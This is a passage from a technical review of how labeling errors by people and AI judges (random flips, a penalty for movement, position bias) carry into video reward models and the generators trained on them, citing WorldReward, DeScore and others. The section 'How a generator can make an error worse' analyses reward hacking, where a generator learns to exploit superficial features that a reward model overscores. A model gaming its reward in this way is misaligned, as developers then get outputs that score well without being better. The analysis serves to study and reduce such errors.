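As long as e is below 0.5, the clip that most people prefer still gets most of the labels, but by a smaller margin. If e is 0.3, the labeler agrees with people 70% of the time. When people prefer A 69% of the time, as in the frisbee example, the labeler marks A as better 57.6% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels learns a score gap of ln(0.576/0.424), or 0.31, instead of 0.8.

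A smaller margin takes more labels to detect. For closely matched clips, chance makes the share of n labels that favor A vary by about 1/(2√n). Random flips multiply the margin by 1 − 2e, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect it equally well. That is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2, 6.25 times at e = 0.3 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

The extra labels should come from new pairs, because asking a judge again about a pair it always gets wrong won't help. But such a mistake can still act as random noise in the reward model's training if nothing in the clips predicts it, because the judge's mistakes on similar pairs then won't consistently favor the same kind of clip.

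The formula is only a rough guide to generator training. It equates a dataset with 20% of its labels flipped with 36% of a clean one, but the generator of Wu, Kag and colleagues did better when trained on the full dataset with 20% of its labels flipped than on half of the clean dataset. One possible reason is that the full dataset also had more varied clips.

### Systematic errors

Now suppose the labeler judges quality as people do but subtracts a penalty for movement. Write q for a clip's quality, m for its amount of movement and c for the strength of the penalty. Then

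P(label is A) = sigmoid((q(A) − c × m(A)) − (q(B) − c × m(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with q − c × m as the reward score. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly therefore learns the penalty along with the quality.

In the frisbee example, suppose the dog leaps for the frisbee in clip A, which has a quality of 1.2 and a movement of 3. The dog barely moves in clip B, which has a quality of 0.4 and a movement of 1. If c is 0.6, A's score becomes 1.2 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6 and B's becomes 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. People prefer A 69% of the time, but the labeler marks A as better only 40% of the time.

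The table shows how often A would win under each kind of error. Each range should contain the result about 95% of the time.

| Labels on pairs like this one | Random flips at 30% | Penalty for movement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% to 67% | 30% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 54% to 61% | 37% to 43% |
| 10,000 | 57% to 59% | 39% to 41% |

Random flips can put the wrong clip ahead by chance in 100 labels, but almost never in 10,000. When the error comes from the penalty, adding labels makes the wrong clip more likely to come out ahead.

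The penalty has no effect when both clips move equally, because the two movement terms cancel. This is why DenseDPO's aligned pairs largely avoid motion bias. A reward model can learn the penalty only if it can detect what the labeler penalizes. Otherwise, the penalized pairs act like random flips in its training data.

### How WorldReward got its labels

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the verdicts or written reasoning of a larger one, the teacher. In *WorldReward* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues trained the same student on three successive versions of the labels, which gives some idea of which mistakes the student learned.

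They made 50,000 video pairs with eight camera-controlled generators, split each pair into three chunks, and kept about 100,000 chunks for training. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled each chunk and wrote out its reasoning. An agent based on GPT-5.5 then audited the annotations. It looked at the starting image and an overview of the frames, opened close-up comparisons when it needed more evidence, and either kept Gemini's verdict or proposed a specific correction.

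People reviewed only annotations that the agent had revised, and they confirmed 87% of the revisions. The agent had revised 42.1% of all annotations, but two thirds of those revisions changed only the written reasoning. It changed at least one winner in about 14% of all annotations, and the overall winner of a chunk in fewer than 4%. Nobody checked the 57.9% that the agent left unchanged, so a mistake that both Gemini and GPT-5.5 make would enter the training data uncorrected.

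The test set has 760 pairs from new images and camera paths, each labeled by majority vote of three annotators. The table gives each model's agreement with these labels, counting ties as a third answer.

| Model | Action | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the student before training | 48.4% | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% | 80.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 79.9% | 69.5% |
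| Student trained on Gemini's annotations | 66.8% | 78.9% | 60.3% |
| Student trained after GPT-5.5's audit | 75.8% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Student trained after human review (WorldReward) | 77.6% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

### Did the student learn Gemini's mistakes?

The student trained on Gemini's annotations scored within about a point of Gemini on every dimension. Like Gemini, it was good at judging appearance and much weaker on motion.

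If Gemini's mistakes had been random, 100,000 examples should have allowed the student to do better than its teacher, but it didn't. The same model reached 71.5% on motion once GPT-5.5 had corrected the annotations, so mistakes in Gemini's annotations must have held it back, not its size. This is much better evidence about what a student inherits than the comparison of VideoRM with GPT-4V, which used two different tests.

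The student and Gemini were each wrong on about 40% of the motion labels, but not necessarily on the same pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 16% of pairs. If the student had copied every mistake, both would be wrong on about 39%. Wang and colleagues report only the overall error rates, not how often both were wrong. Even a large overlap might just mean that some pairs are hard for every model, so a fair test would also need a student trained on human labels.

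The audit improved the student most where GPT-5.5 is better than Gemini. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 8.4 points on action and 8.7 on motion, but the two are about level on appearance. The student gained 9.0 points on action and 11.2 on motion, but only 1.5 on appearance. The student apparently picked up the strengths of the model that corrected its labels, and may have picked up some of that model's weaknesses too.

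The finished WorldReward leads GPT-5.5 by only about 27 pairs each on action and motion. In a second study, with 600 human judgments of 200 pairs, its lead shrank to about one point, well within the margin of error. The safest reading is that WorldReward is about as accurate as GPT-5.5 and clearly more accurate than Gemini on action and motion, which is still a useful result for a model with 9 billion parameters.

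### What does written reasoning add?

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of WorldReward with the same final labels but less of the written reasoning. With labels alone, average agreement across the three dimensions was 72.5%. Adding a short comparison of the two clips raised it to 74.9%, and adding a separate analysis of each clip raised it to 77.3%. The analysis can include details missing from the label, which records only the winning clip, such as which camera command failed.

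But reasoning didn't make up for bad labels. The student trained on Gemini's uncorrected labels and reasoning averaged 68.7%, less than the student trained on corrected labels without reasoning.

Reasoning can also contain mistakes that checking the labels won't catch. In about 28% of WorldReward's annotations, the agent rewrote the reasoning but left every winner unchanged. A developer who kept any annotation with the right winner would have kept all of those faulty explanations.

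*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters reasoning in roughly that way. Its reward model, DeScore, writes an analysis of a clip, and a small scoring module then computes a score from the clip, the prompt and the analysis. People labeled the 22,000 training pairs by how well the clips matched their prompts. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model DeScore starts from, wrote the reasoning for the first training stage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it for the second. In both stages, the researchers kept only reasoning that favored the same clip as the human label.

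The filter removes cases where Gemini disagrees with people about which clip is better, but other mistakes can get through. Gemini also scored the subject, movement, camera, environment and style of each clip, and the second stage rewards DeScore for matching target scores on these aspects. Those targets apparently come from Gemini, since people only compared clips. If Gemini gives a clip credit for a camera pan that never happens, the filter will keep the mistake as long as Gemini still prefers the same clip as people did.

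The table shows how often versions of DeScore picked the clip people preferred, excluding ties on the two public benchmarks. The *VideoGen-RewardBench* figures are for text alignment.

| Version | Held-out pairs | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, no reasoning | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| First stage, with reasoning | 61.5% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| First stage, reasoning sometimes hidden | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
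| Both stages | 73.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

Reasoning added 2.7 to 6.5 points in the first stage, even though the student's own starting model generated it. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on a stronger teacher. Perhaps it helps just to have the clip's contents written out before scoring.

Gemini's contribution is harder to isolate because the second stage introduced its scores along with reinforcement learning and another round of Bradley-Terry training. A version that used Qwen's scores in the second stage would have separated the effect of Gemini's scores from that of the added training.

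Better reasoning doesn't always produce better scores, either. When the second stage trained only the reasoning, without the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on *VideoGen-RewardBench* fell to 64.8%, lower than after the first stage.

Hiding the analysis from the scoring module in some training examples forces the module to learn from the clip as well. This raised accuracy by 1.8 to 4.9 points and should also limit the damage when the analysis is wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues show one clip that DeScore scored correctly despite a flawed analysis, but they don't measure how often this happens.

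### Position bias

A judge that compares two items may favor one because of its position in the prompt. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias with 2,100 pairs of written answers to questions about videos. Because the judges compared written answers, the results may not apply to choices between clips.

Position bias here means the difference between how often a judge picks the first answer and how often it picks the second. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 24.9 percentage points with two votes per pair and 20.1 with eight. Its accuracy rose from 52.8% to 62.9% with the added votes, although part of that rise may come from fewer split votes. Extra votes average out random mistakes, but they left most of the position bias in place.

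A student can have a position bias that didn't come from its labels. Wei and colleagues trained a reward model, VideoGRM, from Qwen3-VL-8B, which had a position bias of 37.4 points with two votes. The labels for VideoGRM's video examples came from checking each answer against a known solution, so they couldn't contain a judge's position bias. VideoGRM still had a bias of 23.4 points, much of it probably left over from Qwen. Finding the same bias in a judge and a student is therefore weak evidence that the student got it from the judge.

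If a judge's choice depends on the order of the two clips, and that order is random, the harm depends on the reward model's design. A model that scores one clip at a time has no access to the order, so labels that depend on it act like random flips, but a model that compares two clips at once can learn to prefer a position.

WorldReward compares two clips at once. In its original training labels, the first clip won on action 62.5% of the time and on visual quality 54.4% of the time. This could be position bias in the labelers, or the better generator may have come first more often. Wang and colleagues balanced the data by adding about 25,000 copies with the two clips swapped and the annotations rewritten to match.

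After balancing, position no longer predicts the winner. But if Gemini chose a clip only because it came first, the swapped copy still has that clip labeled as the winner. Swapping therefore stops the student from learning a position preference but leaves the wrong labels in the data, where they act more like random errors. Wu, Kag and colleagues had the judge compare both orders before labeling, which can remove some of those labels.

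Randomizing the order of the clips in the test set lowered WorldReward's agreement by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. That is reassuring, but without a version trained on the unbalanced data, we can't tell whether the swapped copies kept the drop small.

### Can a developer correct for motion bias?

A developer who knew the size of the movement penalty could add it back to the score. *McSc* attempts a rougher correction while training a generator. Its reward model scores movement separately from other qualities, and the researchers found a strong negative correlation between the movement scores and the others. This alone doesn't prove bias, because generators make more mistakes when a lot is moving. But a generator trained on the overall preference could learn to avoid movement.

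The correction changes the weights of the two clips in the DPO loss. Let d be how much more the winning clip moves than the losing one, adding object and camera movement. Then

weight(better) = 0.5 + sigmoid(d)
weight(worse) = 2 − weight(better)

The winning and losing clips each have a weight of 1 when they move equally. If the winner scores two points lower on movement, its weight falls to 0.62, so the generator learns less from it. But the loser's weight rises to 1.38, which pushes the generator more strongly away from the clip with more movement. This part of the formula seems to work against its purpose.

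The results are still encouraging. On VideoCrafter2, dynamic degree was 42.50 before tuning and 43.26 after tuning with the full correction. It fell to 40.57 when the correction covered only object movement and to 38.65 when it covered only camera movement. All three tuned versions used the same reward model for labeling, so the full correction seems to preserve more movement than either partial correction.

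The paper also compares its result with VideoDPO's dynamic degree of 32.64. VideoDPO used OmniScore labels, so much of the difference could come from the labels rather than the correction. Ordinary DPO on the labels from *McSc* would have been a better comparison, but the paper doesn't report the dynamic degree for that setup.

The method doesn't change the reward model, so any bias in the model will still affect the results when a developer uses it to choose among finished clips. The correction also relies on the reward model's movement scores, so it can't fix a bias that doesn't show up in those scores.

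### How a generator can make an error worse

A small systematic error can do much more damage once a generator trains against the reward model, because the generator learns to produce whatever scores well. Lian and colleagues offer an explanation of how this leads to reward hacking. All their labels come from people, so the problem isn't specific to machine labels.

The plain Bradley-Terry loss pushes the scores of passing clips above those of failing ones but doesn't limit the differences among passing clips. The reward model may therefore score passing clips that share a superficial feature far above equally good clips without it. The effect depends on how training uses the scores. When training compares clips within a group, as it did for IsoWan, a common method subtracts the group's average score from each clip's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage,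 determines how strongly the generator learns from each clip.

Suppose four of eight clips fail and score 0, and the other four pass and score 3. Each passing clip then has an advantage of 1. If one passing clip has the superficial feature and scores 9 instead, its advantage rises to 2.32, while the advantage of the other three falls to 0.26. The generator now learns mostly from the clip with the feature.

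Lian and colleagues reduce this risk by labeling pairs of passing clips as ties. For such a pair, the loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and about 3.0 when they differ by 6, so training pulls the scores of passing clips together. The researchers confirmed that the top clips in a group had smaller advantages with this loss. They warn that the loss suits only qualities for which "pass" means no real difference remains. If "pass" only means "good enough", the tie label hides a real preference.

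A generator tuned with the resulting reward model also scored 0.330 for motion quality, compared with 0.172 for one tuned with the plain loss. But the motion score came from VideoReward, and Li and colleagues found that this score is often higher for clips with less movement. Part of the difference could therefore be due to the clips moving less.

When Lian and colleagues added a loss that treats scoring as a pass-or-fail decision, accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 78.5% without it, but the tuned generator's motion score was only 0.115. They think the added loss made scores too similar for the generator to learn from small differences in quality. Evidently, a reward model can fail by losing the differences between good clips as well as by exaggerating them.

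Annotation noise can also spread when a developer reuses labels. Lian and colleagues paired passing and failing clips from different prompts, which produced 500,000 training pairs from about 250,000 labeled clips. Each clip appears in four pairs on average, so one wrong label can affect several pairs, as it can in VideoPrefer. Accuracy was nearly the same with pairs from different prompts (76.7%) as with pairs from the same prompt (76.8%). But the formula for random errors applies only to independent judgments, so a developer can't use it with all 500,000 pairs.

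Wang and colleagues checked for exploitation more directly. They tuned one version of a generator with WorldReward and another with a geometric measurement and an image reward model, then asked people to compare the two. For visual quality, people preferred the WorldReward version in 48.9% of judgments and the other in 25.2%. With WorldReward as the judge, the figures were 55.9% and 27.3%, so it slightly overstated the improvement, but people clearly saw one too. For following camera commands, people's preference was much closer, at 39.8% to 34.8%. GPT-5.5 also favored the WorldReward version, but it had helped correct the training labels, so the human judgments are the better check.

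### Which errors have researchers traced to the labels?

To show that an error passes from labeler to student, a researcher has to change the labels and see whether the student changes too. Such evidence exists for few of the errors described so far.

| Error | Where researchers found it | Evidence that it passes through labels |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged camera commands and motion | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a student trained on its annotations | The student improved after GPT-5.5 corrected the annotations |
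| Random flips | Human labels that researchers reversed on purpose | Generators got worse as the share of flips rose |
| Preference for little movement | Human labels and some reward models | A generator moved less after training on VisionReward's labels |
| Preference for a position | Judges of written answers, and VideoGRM | Not tested |
| Failure to notice frame order | GPT-4.1 and most reward models | Not tested |
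| Reliance on generator identity | Possibly VideoReward | Not tested for machine labels |
| Preference for longer clips | The pairwise judge in WorldReasonBench | Not tested |

The evidence on movement concerns a reward model that labels clips for a generator. None of the studies discussed here tests whether a reward model learns motion bias from a proprietary judge's labels, even though such judges are commonly used to label training data for reward models.

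Finding the same error in a judge and a reward model doesn't show that the error came from the judge. VideoReward does poorly on shuffled clips, but it was trained on human labels, so a judge can't be the cause. A judge that can't detect shuffling would also label shuffled pairs almost at random. Those labels would give a reward model no useful information, but they wouldn't teach it to prefer shuffled clips.

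A direct test would be to train the same starting model three times on the same clips, once with human labels, once with the judge's labels, and once with human labels randomly flipped at the judge's error rate. If the second and third models performed equally well, the judge's mistakes would have acted like random noise. If the second was worse, for example at ranking moving clips above frozen ones, the difference would measure the effect of the judge's systematic errors. The DenseDPO experiments come closest to this test, with human, flipped and GPT labels for one generator, but GPT labeled far more pairs than people did, and the flip rates weren't matched to GPT's error rate.
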